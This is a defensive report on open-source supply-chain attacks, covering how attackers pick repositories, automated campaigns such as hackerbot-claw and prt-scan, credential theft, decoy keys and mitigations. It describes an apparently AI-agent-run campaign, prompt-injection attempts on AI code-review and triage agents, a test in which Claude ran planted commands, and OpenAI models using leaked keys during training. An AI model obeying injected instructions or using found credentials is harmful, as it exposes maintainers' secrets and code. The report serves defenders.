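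TeamPCP most likely reached LiteLLM by chance and then chose it for its popularity. If so, the group assessed the project's value after it had already broken in. Being an unlikely target at first gives a project little protection if its credentials end up in a collection that someone later sorts by project size.

### Signals of value

Download counts are the easiest signal to find. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Many of these installations are automated, which may suit an attacker who wants credentials, because automated builds often have access to secrets. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installations didn't pin a version and so took the newest one. This share matters as much as the total because a malicious version may be taken down quickly.

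An attacker can use the number of dependents, meaning other projects that use the code, to find valuable targets that don't stand out by downloads. Few people outside software development would have heard of changed-files, but it ran inside the workflows of thousands of projects. Security scanners are similar, because teams run them automatically on code they are about to release.

Publishing rights can make an obscure repository valuable to an attacker. The small SpotBugs repository mattered because its token gave access to the main one. The names of secrets can reveal such rights, as they did at PyTorch. Boost Security's researchers counted more than 230 secrets that LiteLLM's scanning job could access. The logs hid the secrets' values but showed their names, including those of publishing credentials for PyPI.

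Projects with well-known users are also more attractive to attackers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reported that a small number of the foundation's projects used Trivy's action in their build workflows. Anyone can see this in a public project's workflow files. SC Media cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the March attack on LiteLLM affected about 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia and Samsung. CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed and cautions that its figures need independent verification. An attacker can choose a target using much rougher estimates.

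### Signals of weakness

A project with few maintainers has fewer people to review changes and notice an intrusion, and an outsider can estimate how many maintainers it has from the commit history. There is little evidence that attackers choose projects this way, but having few people with access can slow the response to an intrusion.

LiteLLM was compromised for the second time in October 2026, in an attack that began with a leaked key. The attackers published a malicious version at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that PyPI's copies were frozen by 6:23, but the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour while the team woke the people who could remove them. LiteLLM is a company with a security director, and removing a malicious release could take much longer at a project whose only maintainer is asleep.

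Attackers have more time to use a leaked or stolen credential when a project is slow to revoke it. Somebody at LiteLLM committed the leaked key to a public repository on 27 May. The team deleted the file about three hours later and noted that it had to revoke the key, but nobody did, and the attacker used it on 10 October. An outsider could see that someone had deleted the file in a hurry, but could only learn that the key still worked by trying it. The SpotBugs token also stayed valid for three months after it was stolen, and attackers got back into Trivy because Aqua had not fully replaced its credentials.

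Unanswered reports may be the most useful signal of the three, since a public report can describe a flaw and show that nobody has fixed it. Private reports don't help an attacker until someone publishes them, as Khan did after failing to reach Cline. A long list of old, unanswered issues is weaker evidence, because the maintainers may have abandoned the project or fix security problems quickly and ignore everything else.

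### Deciding which repository to secure first

A maintainer with several repositories can combine these signals into a rough ranking:

priority = reach × likelihood of entry ÷ effort

Reach is the number of organisations that would run an attacker's code, likelihood of entry is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and effort is the number of days the attacker would need. The score is the number of organisations an attacker could expect to reach per day of work.

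This is an illustration, not a measured model of how attackers decide. The repositories and all the numbers below are invented.

Suppose Ilse looks after three repositories. The first holds Scrivenet, which 400 organisations use and her team guards well. The second is a carelessly configured demo app whose code two organisations have copied. The third is a small action that writes release notes. Only Scrivenet uses it, and nobody has looked at its settings for two years.

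| Repository | Reach | Likelihood of entry | Effort in days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrivenet | 400 | 0.05 | 10 | 2 |
| Demonstration app | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Release-notes action, counting only its direct user | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Release-notes action, counting everyone it could reach | 400 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

The release-notes action has the fewest direct users, but it runs inside the workflow that publishes Scrivenet, so an attacker who controlled it could publish an altered package to all 400 organisations. Even after Ilse doubles the effort to allow for the extra step, the action's score is 20 times Scrivenet's, so she should secure the action first.

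Her guesses could be badly wrong without changing that decision. If the likelihood of entry were only 0.1 and the effort 16 days, the action would still score 2.5, slightly more than Scrivenet. She also doesn't have to find every flaw in the action. If she moves it to a separate workflow with no access to publishing, its reach falls to one and its score to 0.2.

The formula counts all users equally, but an attacker interested in a cryptocurrency exchange would care about some users more than others. It also leaves out motives unrelated to reach, such as T's political reason for attacking Israeli security companies, which download counts would not have predicted.

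It also assumes that the attacker still has to break in. An attacker who already holds a working token for a project is almost certain to get in with almost no effort, so the project's appeal as a target depends almost entirely on its reach. TeamPCP was probably in that position with LiteLLM. If Ilse learns that one of her tokens has leaked, she should revoke it before anything else on her list, however well she has guarded the repository it opens.

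## Automated scanning of thousands of repositories

Ilse's ranking assumes that each attempt takes days, so an attacker has to choose between targets. A program that tests a repository in minutes lets an attacker try every project that looks weak, including a release-notes action that no human attacker would have noticed.

### How the cycle works

The program first collects candidates, which it can find through GitHub's code search, topic labels, or API (the interface other programs use to request data). Datadog Security Labs describes campaigns that used the API to map whole organisations in bulk. Some sent requests from dormant "ghost" accounts, and others used tokens that real users had leaked. OffSeq's *Ghost Accounts Abuse GitHub API in Mass Recon Campaign* dates this activity to at least October 2025. According to Datadog, such a map rarely gives an attacker much access on its own.

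Next, the program filters the candidates by their signals. To find weak workflows, it downloads each project's workflow files and keeps those that combine a privileged trigger with input from strangers. Simple rules misclassify many workflows, so Wang and colleagues checked their results by hand, but an attacker can instead attack the project and see whether the attack works.

The test is usually a pull request or a comment. If the workflow runs the attacker's command, the command collects whatever secrets it can reach and sends them to the attacker. If nothing happens, the attacker has wasted only one pull request, and the program moves on to the next repository.

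Stolen secrets lead to more targets. Suppose the program gets into the release-notes action and finds one of Ilse's tokens. The attacker can use the token to list every repository she can change, including Scrivenet. The attacker can then add a malicious workflow to Scrivenet under her name, even if her team wrote the existing workflows carefully. Someone who already has a collection of stolen tokens can start at this step without searching for a weakness.

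### hackerbot-claw

In February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of well-known projects. On its profile, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", one of Anthropic's models, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) investigated the campaign for StepSecurity in *hackerbot-claw*. According to the account's description, the bot loaded an index of 9 classes of weakness with 47 sub-patterns, scanned repositories for them, checked what it found and launched a demonstration attack.

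Sharma found seven targets, including ai-discovery-agent, a Microsoft AI repository; Aqua Security's scanner Trivy; another scanner made by Datadog; and awesome-go, a list of Go software with more than 140,000 stars. In most of the attacks the bot tried to run the same short command, but it adapted the delivery to each project's workflow. It hid the command in a branch name at Microsoft, in a file name at Datadog, and in a script at Akri, where anyone could start the workflow by posting a certain comment. At awesome-go it made six attempts in 18 hours, and the last two succeeded, giving the attacker a token that could change code and merge pull requests.

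BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* dates the main campaign to a period of about 37 hours, from the morning of 27 February to the evening of 28 February. The investigators also found a throwaway account that had tried the same technique on a New Relic test repository a month earlier. That may have been a rehearsal, though some evidence suggests that somebody was reusing a public training exercise.

Sharma's report gives three different success counts. The introduction says the attacker ran code at "at least 4 out of 7" targets, a list further down says at least six, and the closing summary says five. The individual results explain most of the difference:

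| Target | Result according to Sharma |
|---|---|
| awesome-go | Confirmed, and the attacker stole a token |
| Akri | Confirmed |
| Trivy | Confirmed, and the attacker took over the repository |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Likely, because a step that should take milliseconds took over two minutes |
| Datadog's scanner | Likely, because of a similar delay and a rapid emergency fix |
| RustPython | Partial: the machine began to run the command, but an encoding error stopped it |
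| ambient-code/platform | Failed |

Three successes are therefore well established. Counting the likely ones brings the total to five, and adding RustPython makes six. The figure of four may be left over from an earlier version of the report. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), a separate investigation for Pillar Security, confirms the same three. Wiz later described all seven attacks as successful, which is inconsistent with both investigations.

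Trivy suffered the most damage. The bot's pull request triggered a privileged workflow that exposed a personal access token, and 19 minutes later somebody used the token to change the repository directly. The attacker replaced the project's front page with a joke about having revoked the token for the owners' own good. According to Sharma's summary of Aqua Security's disclosure, the attacker also renamed the repository, made it private, deleted years of releases, and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace for code-editor extensions.

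Sources disagree about whether the bot was responsible for the February takeover. Sharma cites build logs and a commit under the bot's name as evidence that it was, but ramimac, a timeline of the Trivy attacks, lists the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. The takeover was separate from TeamPCP's attack on Trivy's users in March.

The attacker's one clear failure was at ambient-code/platform, which had Claude review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's instructions for the agent with a friendly request to deface the front page, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. It also refused a second version disguised as ordinary review guidelines. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

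Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, but the workflow also barred Claude from writing files or pushing changes. If the trick had worked, Claude could have posted the false approval but not altered the code. Maintainers can't rely on Claude to refuse, because in Khan's test on a copy of Cline's repository, it ran the planted commands every time.

### prt-scan

A cruder campaign began on 11 March, three weeks before the researcher Charlie Eriksen exposed it. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces it to six GitHub accounts with related email addresses. The first account opened 10 pull requests, mostly to small projects. The last account opened its first pull request two minutes after it was created, and over 475 more in the next 26 hours. The attacker opened well over 500 in total.

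The attacker searched for repositories with the pull_request_target trigger, copied each one, and added a malicious command to a file that the project's tests or build might run. The trigger was a weak filter, because many workflows use it safely. SafeDep's *prt-scan* calls the approach "spray-and-pray" and notes that the attacker needed only one project with the wrong combination of settings.

Wiz analysed more than 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successes were at small hobby projects and exposed only a temporary token for the workflow run. Larger targets, including the AI company Jina AI, blocked the attack with protections such as requiring a maintainer's approval before a newcomer's workflow runs. But the attacker also stole some cloud keys and compromised 106 versions of at least two npm packages that shared a maintainer.

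The program often attempted changes that didn't suit the target repository, and Wiz sums up the campaign as "automation, not understanding". For example, the program put a Rust build file into a Python project, and it tried to create new workflows with tokens that usually lacked permission to do so.

### Campaigns that start with stolen accounts

hackerbot-claw and prt-scan had to find projects that would run a stranger's code. An attacker who has a maintainer's token can skip that search, because the token already works on every repository the maintainer can change.

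Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading program in MITRE's catalogue, used this method on npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the program searched the developer's machine for credentials with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's free scanner. If it found an npm token, it used the developer's publishing rights to release infected versions of their own packages.

GhostAction, a campaign that also dates from September 2025, plants workflows that steal secrets. Its first wave took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The attackers probably got their tokens from logs of infected computers or from earlier leaks. They do reconnaissance only after they control an account, reading each repository's workflow files for the names of secrets. They then add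 a workflow, disguised as a security audit, that collects those secrets.

On 8 October 2026 the attackers used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote a popular game engine, to plant the workflow in 27 repositories. Eight hours later they used Henry Wu's account to plant it in 318 more within 16 minutes. Wu's repositories included the AI projects pyllama and chatllama. The new version also searched all the files and their full history for credentials, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) notes that it reached even repositories inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attackers took everything they could access rather than selecting by value.

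Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) and Poireault's report a month later describe the same campaign, although Socket's headline gives hundreds of repositories and Poireault attributes a count of tens of thousands to Socket. The accounts, the date and the planted workflow match, and The Hacker News was already citing the same Socket page for the larger number on 9 October. Kitao's and Wu's accounts together explain the smaller figure, while the larger one covers more than 500 accounts.

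GitGuardian later counted about 1,900 compromised users and more than 30,000 targeted repositories, as The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports. The attackers first returned to 160 earlier victims, apparently hoping that some had never replaced their secrets, and moved on to 28,000 new repositories 20 minutes later.

The workflows in those 30,000 repositories named only 3,174 secrets, or about one for every ten repositories. In a smaller wave that September, which GitGuardian thought was more manual, the attackers had targeted 2,577 secrets in 772 repositories, an average of more than three each. In the larger wave, they took every repository they could reach, including many that contained little worth stealing. The count of 3,174 excludes keys in the repositories' files and history, so the attackers may have taken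 more.

Another campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). In each repository, the attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request to check that a stolen token could make changes. About one in six of these pull requests went to repositories that the account's owner could write to but didn't own. The attacker then planted a program that stole secrets, including cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools. The program ran in at least 1,835 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

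Attackers also target accounts that others have already compromised. According to Zorz, an account that GhostAction had compromised in October was significantly more likely to be compromised by wfx-loot. In over 100 cases, the wfx-loot attacker put the new program inside the workflow file that GhostAction had planted. Aikido still thinks different people were responsible. A maintainer who removes a malicious workflow but keeps the old token may therefore be attacked again by somebody else.

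### Why a low success rate still pays

In wfx-loot, the attacker is known to have obtained something from 1,835 of 61,764 repositories, or about 3%. The other 97% were not all failed thefts. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attacker planted the stealing program only in the "thousands of repositories" where the token and the repository's set-up would let it run. The other pull requests served to filter out unsuitable repositories. If the program went into 5,000 repositories, for example, it ran in about 37% of them.

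The campaigns' success rates therefore measure different things:

| Campaign | What the total counts | Total | Known successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | Projects known to have been attacked | 7 | 3 to 6 | 43% to 86% |
| prt-scan | Attempts that Wiz analysed | Over 450 | Not stated exactly | Under 10% |
| wfx-loot | Repositories probed with stolen accounts | 61,764 | At least 1,835 | About 3% |

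hackerbot-claw's share looks high partly because its seven targets had already passed its filter. Nobody has published how many repositories it scanned and rejected. The wfx-loot figure is a minimum, since the attacker deleted evidence and researchers can't see private repositories.

An attacker makes money if the average value of a success, multiplied by the chance of success, is more than the cost of an attempt. Claude's review of the malicious pull request cost $0.39, which is a rough guide to the cost of having a model read a small change. If an attacker's program spent the same amount on each repository and succeeded 3% of the time, each success would cost $13. At the same success rate, a person who spent two hours on each repository, at $50 an hour, would cost over $3,300 per success. Most projects aren't worth that much to a thief, but automation could make a great many of them profitable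 to attack.

Even if the program worked only once in a thousand attempts, it would cost only $390 per success. After hackerbot-claw attacked Datadog, the company made a similar point, writing that such agents "lower the cost of experimentation for attackers" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki).

The results behind that average also vary enormously. Most of prt-scan's successes produced a token that soon expired. At the other extreme, Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how TeamPCP started from a badly configured workflow and used a single stolen token to poison five software ecosystems in five days. One result like that would make up for a very large number of failures.

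Attackers still have to sort and use what the program collects, and TeamPCP seems to have had more stolen credentials than it could exploit. Attackers also risk arrest. Flare reported on 27 August 2026 that two people allegedly behind TeamPCP had been arrested that day.

A change at GitHub can also stop thousands of attempts at once. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) followed a campaign that used tokens from more than 850 stolen accounts to plant over 13,500 branches, each with a workflow meant to print the repository's secrets. Since July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was held and produced nothing. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the attack worked.

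The hold doesn't catch everything in public repositories either, since GhostAction's workflow ran in some of them on 8 October. GitHub began blocking it the next day, and two later waves stole no secrets. The attackers then changed their method. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that they sent a maintainer a fake GitHub security alert to steal a login, and added a hidden program to repositories to infect developers' own machines. Low-effort attempts stop being worthwhile when they all fail for the same reason, but an attacker can use the same accounts to try something else.

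### What AI adds to the search

Much of the cycle needs no AI. An ordinary script can list repositories, look for a trigger in a workflow file and recognise a key by its format. The largest campaigns, GhostAction and wfx-loot, relied on stolen tokens, and the researchers who studied them don't credit AI with finding the targets.

AI could help more with the judgement in between, such as working out how to exploit an unusual workflow or what to change after a failed attempt. This fits the behaviour of hackerbot-claw, which used a different technique for nearly every project and kept adjusting its attack on awesome-go until it worked. BoostSecurity's investigators say hackerbot-claw used the agent OpenClaw to find and attack targets at scale.

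How independently it worked is less certain. Sharma calls it an autonomous bot, but Cohen says "autonomous or semi-autonomous", and Pillar Security lists the model only as "claimed". The model's name and the 47 sub-patterns come from the account's own description, and the author of that description wanted attention and donations. A skilled person with a few scripts could have produced the same pull requests in 37 hours, although an agent would have made the work easier.

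Wiz infers that the prt-scan attacker used AI because the attacker worked quickly, the program adapted to each project's programming language, and the code followed the project's conventions. Speed is weak evidence, since any script can open 475 pull requests in 26 hours, or about 18 an hour. The adapted code is more convincing, and so are some of the mistakes, such as adding a file that made no sense in the project. If Wiz is right, AI helped an unskilled attacker make hundreds of plausible-looking attempts, most of which failed.

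Models can search for secrets, as OpenAI's did on GitHub during training. Because this happened inside an AI company, it doesn't show how often criminals use models this way.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used the accounts at every stage from reconnaissance to the final damage, and used 67.3% of them to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic emphasises the use of AI in the later, more complex stages of an attack, and concludes that the most dangerous attackers now stand out more for how well they orchestrate the work than for their technical skill.

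A newer threat report, Anthropic (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It argues that people worry too much about AI inventing new exploits, relative to AI helping attackers work faster, reach more targets and use fewer resources. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. That claim would fit the number of attempts in prt-scan better than their results.

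Neither the study nor the newer report measures how much AI improves the search for weak repositories. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, and the 832 accounts are those it caught and could describe in detail. A request to explain a public workflow file is harder to recognise as malicious than a request to write malware, because it looks like ordinary programming. Reconnaissance may therefore be more common among attackers who use AI than the bans suggest.

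## What maintainers can see of the search

Ilse can't see what people look for in Scrivenet, whereas Anthropic can see what people ask its models. If an attacker opens her workflow file in a browser, GitHub counts one more visitor. If the attacker downloads the whole repository, GitHub counts one more copy, and the attacker then searches it on their own machine. An attacker who searches somebody else's copy, as Truffle Security did when it looked for keys in a snapshot of public code, leaves no trace that Ilse can see.

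MITRE warns that this kind of search is hard to detect because it is very common, trying to detect it produces many false alarms, and it may happen where the target can't see it. MITRE suggests watching for later stages of the attack instead, such as the first attempt to get in.

### What GitHub shows, and for how long

Anyone who can push changes to a repository can see its traffic for the past 14 days, according to GitHub's *Viewing traffic to a repository*. This includes visitors, popular pages, the sites visitors came from, and full clones, which are complete copies. It leaves out fetches, which update an existing copy. If an attacker cloned Scrivenet in spring and has fetched changes every night since, none of those fetches appear in Ilse's clone count.

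The figures also don't identify who made the clones. GitHub's *Clone Graphs* explains that maintainers see the number of clones each day and how many different users or anonymous internet addresses made them. If Scrivenet's clones jump from 30 to 70 in a day, the extra 40 could come from a university class, a clinic's servers or an attacker's program. Ilse can keep a longer record by having a program save the daily totals from the API described in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository traffic*, but it would still contain only totals.

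| What the attacker does | What the owner can see |
|---|---|
| Searches a copy that somebody else made | Nothing |
| Reads files on GitHub | A higher visitor count, for 14 days |
| Clones the repository | A higher clone count, for 14 days |
| Forks the repository | An account name in the list of forks, while the fork and the account exist |
| Opens a pull request or posts a comment | The text, the account name and any workflow run it starts |

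Even the account names can disappear. By the time investigators looked for the throwaway accounts used in the agentkit attack, the accounts and all their public activity had vanished from GitHub. Gil and colleagues suspect that the attacker deliberately hid the accounts by changing their email addresses to disposable ones, though only GitHub could confirm this. GitHub forbids disposable addresses and hides accounts that use them.

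### The gap in the audit log

GitHub also keeps an audit log of who changed what in an organisation or repository. In March 2025, Gil and colleagues found that on GitHub's free plan this log didn't record changes to version labels. The attacker had changed a reviewdog version label to send users to malicious code. That code was in a commit from a deleted fork, so reviewdog's maintainer had no suspicious branch or pull request to find either.

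GitHub may have since closed this gap. A maintainer on the free plan can check by moving a version label in a test repository and looking for the change in the audit log. If the change doesn't appear, the log can't be used to confirm that the project's labels still point to the right code.

Using their own tools, the investigators traced the malicious commits to a fork made by a since-deleted account. The fork was gone, but its commits were still readable through reviewdog's repository, where GitHub displays a warning that they belong to no branch. Four other commits that the attacker had used in tests were gone. The investigators also retrieved the logs of agentkit's workflow after Coinbase had deleted the workflow file, and these confirmed that agentkit had run the attacker's code.

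GitHub may notice misuse that a maintainer has missed, but not always quickly. It contacted the SpotBugs maintainer on 21 March, ten days after the attacker used the maintainer's token to invite a stranger into the project.

### When scouting becomes visible

Attackers become easier to notice when they need to test something on the project's own systems. Before that, a fork may be the only sign, and a weak one. The account that forked three Coinbase repositories within four minutes might have looked odd to anyone watching all three, but it ran its tests only in its own fork.

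A newcomer's first pull request is also hard to judge. The typo fix submitted to PyTorch looked helpful, and in most projects it would have been. A comment containing a command that starts a workflow is easier to interpret, because few strangers have a reason to post such a command. The length of a workflow run can also be a clue, as it was in hackerbot-claw's attack on Microsoft.

Datadog, one of hackerbot-claw's targets, has published an unusually detailed account of noticing an attack at this stage. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper explain that the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from its own staff and outsiders. An AI system called BewAIre classifies the changes in each one as benign or malicious. If it classifies them as malicious, it sends the security team an alert that includes the reasons.

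On 27 February 2026, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request with a command hidden in a file name. The project's workflow tried to run the command 17 seconds later but failed, and BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after the pull request was opened. Eighteen minutes later, the attacker opened a second pull request, and this time the command worked. Datadog merged a fix that afternoon, about 11 hours after the first attempt.

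Datadog detected the attack very quickly, but not in time to stop it. Its other precautions limited the damage. According to its audit logs, the attacker pushed a new branch with a harmless commit. The company's rules prevented workflows from changing the main branch or the version labels, and the run had no important secrets to steal. The account also confirms that the attacker ran code at Datadog, which Sharma had rated only as likely.

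About two hours after the first pull request, the same account posted two issues in Datadog's main repository. They contained instructions for the agent that sorts incoming issues, which detected the attack and ignored the instructions. Hamsen and colleagues noticed that the attacker had told the agent to disregard specific protections in its prompt, so the attacker had evidently read the prompt beforehand. Nothing in the write-up suggests that Datadog noticed anyone reading the prompt at the time.

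Ilse has no equivalent of BewAIre. She would probably learn of such a pull request from an ordinary notification, perhaps the next morning.

### How decoy credentials work

Maintainers can't see when someone reads a key, but they can detect attempts to use one by planting a decoy credential, a fake secret that raises an alarm when someone tries it. The most common kind is a key for Amazon's cloud, AWS. In *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) give the reasons for this choice: thieves want AWS keys because they may give access to expensive computers, and defenders can easily make the keys harmless and monitor their use.

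A decoy key is a real key that AWS recognises. Suppose Ilse creates one for an empty account, adds a rule that refuses every request, and leaves the key unused in an old settings file. When a thief tries it, AWS refuses the request and records the time, the internet address and what the thief tried to do. A monitoring service then alerts her. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a similar set-up in which only the request to identify the key's owner still succeeded, which helps convince thieves that the key is genuine.

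Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes that decoys raise few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. This is less true in a public repository than in private places, because many harmless programs search public repositories for keys. Ilse could instead put her decoy on the runner. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free action from the security company Tracebit that plants decoy AWS keys during workflow runs. An outsider can't read those keys on GitHub, so an alarm would suggest that someone's code had run inside the workflow or that the run had leaked its secrets.

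According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens*, an attacker inside the company's systems triggered an alert by checking whether a decoy AWS key worked. The alert was the main sign of the break-in, which the company contained within minutes.

### How soon strangers try a published key

Several researchers have published keys on purpose and timed the first attempt to use them. In the clearest experiment on repositories, *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), the company Codatus put one working AWS key in each of 75 private repositories. It then made the repositories public in five groups of 15, each for a different period, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. No outsider used a key from the 60-second group. Outsiders used the other keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository was private again.

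In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes a test in which the security company Entro leaked AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The keys gave tightly limited access to services that included AI models. Some visitors first checked how much the account spent or which models it could run. They then tried hundreds of times to run models, but Entro's restrictions blocked every attempt. Cabra doesn't say how many keys Entro leaked or separate the times for GitHub from those for the other sites.

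Two other experiments used servers instead of repositories, which let the researchers see when a visitor took a key. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes five days of watching AWS keys on exposed AI servers. hrbrmstr watched decoy AWS keys on web servers, and visitors took more than 50 in six days. One visitor's program also requested the settings files of AI coding tools and OpenAI and Anthropic credentials, and tried the stolen AWS keys on the cheapest of Amazon's own AI models.

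| Experiment | Where the keys were | Time to first use | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub repositories that had just become public | 6 minutes at the earliest, usually about 8 | Publication |
| Entro (Cabra) | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 9 minutes at the earliest, 17 on average | Publication |
| CyberDesserts | Exposed AI servers | About 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | A visitor reading the key |
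| hrbrmstr | Web servers | About 10 seconds | A visitor taking the key |

Programs seem to test a key within seconds of reading it, so most of the wait on GitHub is probably the time a scanner takes to find the repository. peternovakdev, who ran the Codatus experiment, thinks scanners repeatedly check GitHub's public event feed and that new repositories appear there after a delay.

Earlier tests found even shorter times. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) lists such experiments going back to 2020. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* states its result in the title, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a Cybenari test in which somebody used a key from GitHub within 127 seconds. The difference may come from the method, since Codatus made whole private repositories public, while keys more often leak when somebody commits them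 to a project that is already public.

These four recent experiments show that thieves try to use AWS keys to access AI models. None reports planting a key issued by a model hub or an AI provider, so they don't show how soon somebody would try a Hugging Face token like the one in Ilse's notebook.

A maintainer can't count on the platforms to act before attackers do. GitHub's scanner reported Codatus' keys to AWS as soon as the repositories became public, but AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to restrict the keys. Real attackers can finish much sooner. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that carry out attacks, to search GitHub for application secrets and then act inside the victims' systems. Antipov's *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли*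 (2026) reports that in one case, data was stolen from a store of cloud secrets only five minutes after the search began.

### What an alarm or a silence can mean

An alarm from a decoy in a public repository may have nothing to do with an attack. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, so many alerts arrived that the contributor turned them off. Almost all the attempts to use the keys came from one company. Truffle Security tested the keys in its snapshot nearly a year after the snapshot closed, so a decoy among them could have raised an alarm long after its owner had deleted it. An AI model could also set off an alarm, since Kovacs reports that OpenAI's models used leaked keys during training.

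The visitor's next actions are a better guide. In the Codatus experiment, 134 of the 139 uses only checked that the key worked, which either a security researcher or a thief who wants to sell the key might do. One visitor went further and listed the account's servers and databases, which is harder to explain as research. Some thieves may skip the check. Entro never saw it, and Cabra suggests that attackers avoid it because defenders watch for it, though Codatus' results show that many others still use it.

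An alarm is stronger evidence that someone has searched a repository than the lack of one is that nobody has. GitGuardian found keys in nine of Codatus' repositories and emailed a warning. Codatus couldn't link any use of a key to GitGuardian, so without the emails it would not have known that GitGuardian had found the keys. An attacker interested in a project's workflows or abandoned model names has no reason to try a key.

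AI agents can also find keys without using them. Antipov describes a laboratory test in which GitGuardian gave an agent, built on ARTEX and a Claude model, a copy of a repository with nine fake secrets but no secret scanner. In each of the nine runs where it began searching, the agent found eight of the secrets, including one that remained only in the project's history. The model's restrictions kept it from trying any of them, so a decoy among the eight would have raised no alarm.

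## How maintainers can reduce the exposure

Decoys miss some intruders, so Ilse can't wait for a warning before she acts. She can remove some of the signals attackers look for. Others, such as her workflow files, have to stay public, but she can make them much less useful to an attacker.

| Signal an outsider can see | Measure | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A secret in the files or their history | Revoke it, then decide whether to clean the history | Somebody may already have used it |
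| Saved output in notebooks | Strip the output before each commit | Earlier commits still contain it |
| The name of a stored publishing key | Replace the key with a short-lived identity | Whoever controls the workflow can still publish |
| A company key in an employee's own repository | Search the team's personal accounts and limit what each key can do | Accounts the company doesn't know about |
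| A privileged workflow that uses outsiders' code or text | An ordinary trigger and a read-only token | Other workflows that comments or issues can start |
| A long-lived runner | A fresh machine for each job | Theft during the job itself |
| An agent that reads strangers' text | No secrets and no write access | Misleading comments, and misuse of the model's own key |
| An action named by a movable label | Pin it to a fingerprint | Unpinned components inside it, and missed security fixes |
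| A model named without a version | Name the exact commit and use a data-only format | The chosen version may itself be bad |
| A name that nobody owns | Keep old accounts and register placeholders | Old names in other people's code |
| An unanswered public report of a flaw | A private contact for reports | Some people will still report in public |

### Revoking secrets before cleaning up

Maintainers who find their Hugging Face token in an old notebook should revoke it before editing the file. Once revoked, the token no longer works in any fork, clone or archive, including copies they don't know about.

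GitHub followed this order when it cleaned up its own code, which took nine months. Its scanner had raised more than 20,000 alerts across over 15,000 repositories. About 18,000 of the alerts came from five repositories and were all for inactive secrets such as test data, and the security team closed them within days. The team revoked or replaced exposed secrets where it could before considering whether the remaining risk justified rewriting the history. It generally refused to delete old repositories, because investigators would need their records if somebody had misused a key. The project shows that a well-staffed company can clear a large backlog, but GitHub doesn't estimate how many attacks it prevented.

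A small team also has to sort real alerts from false ones, and the quickest way is to test whether the key still works. But GitGuardian says that teams that prioritize only the secrets a program can validate will miss 46% of the critical ones. A maintainer who can't tell whether an old database password still works should replace it anyway.

A maintainer should also revoke an exposed secret soon. Of the valid secrets that GitGuardian detected in 2025, 77% still worked when it retested them, compared with 64% of those from 2022. These are different groups of secrets, but the small gap suggests that owners who don't revoke a secret early rarely do so later.

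GitHub has a service that lets people revoke leaked GitHub tokens wherever they find them. In March 2026, GitHub expanded it to cover tokens used by apps as well as personal tokens. Keys for other services must be revoked with each provider, so maintainers should write down where to revoke each one and who can log in to do it.

### Keeping new secrets out

GitHub's push protection feature can block an upload that contains a recognisable secret. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* announced in 2024 that the feature would be on by default for all public repositories. The 28.65 million secrets that GitGuardian counted in 2025 got through after that change, so Ilse can't rely on push protection alone. That total doesn't measure how well the feature works, because it leaves out the uploads GitHub blocked.

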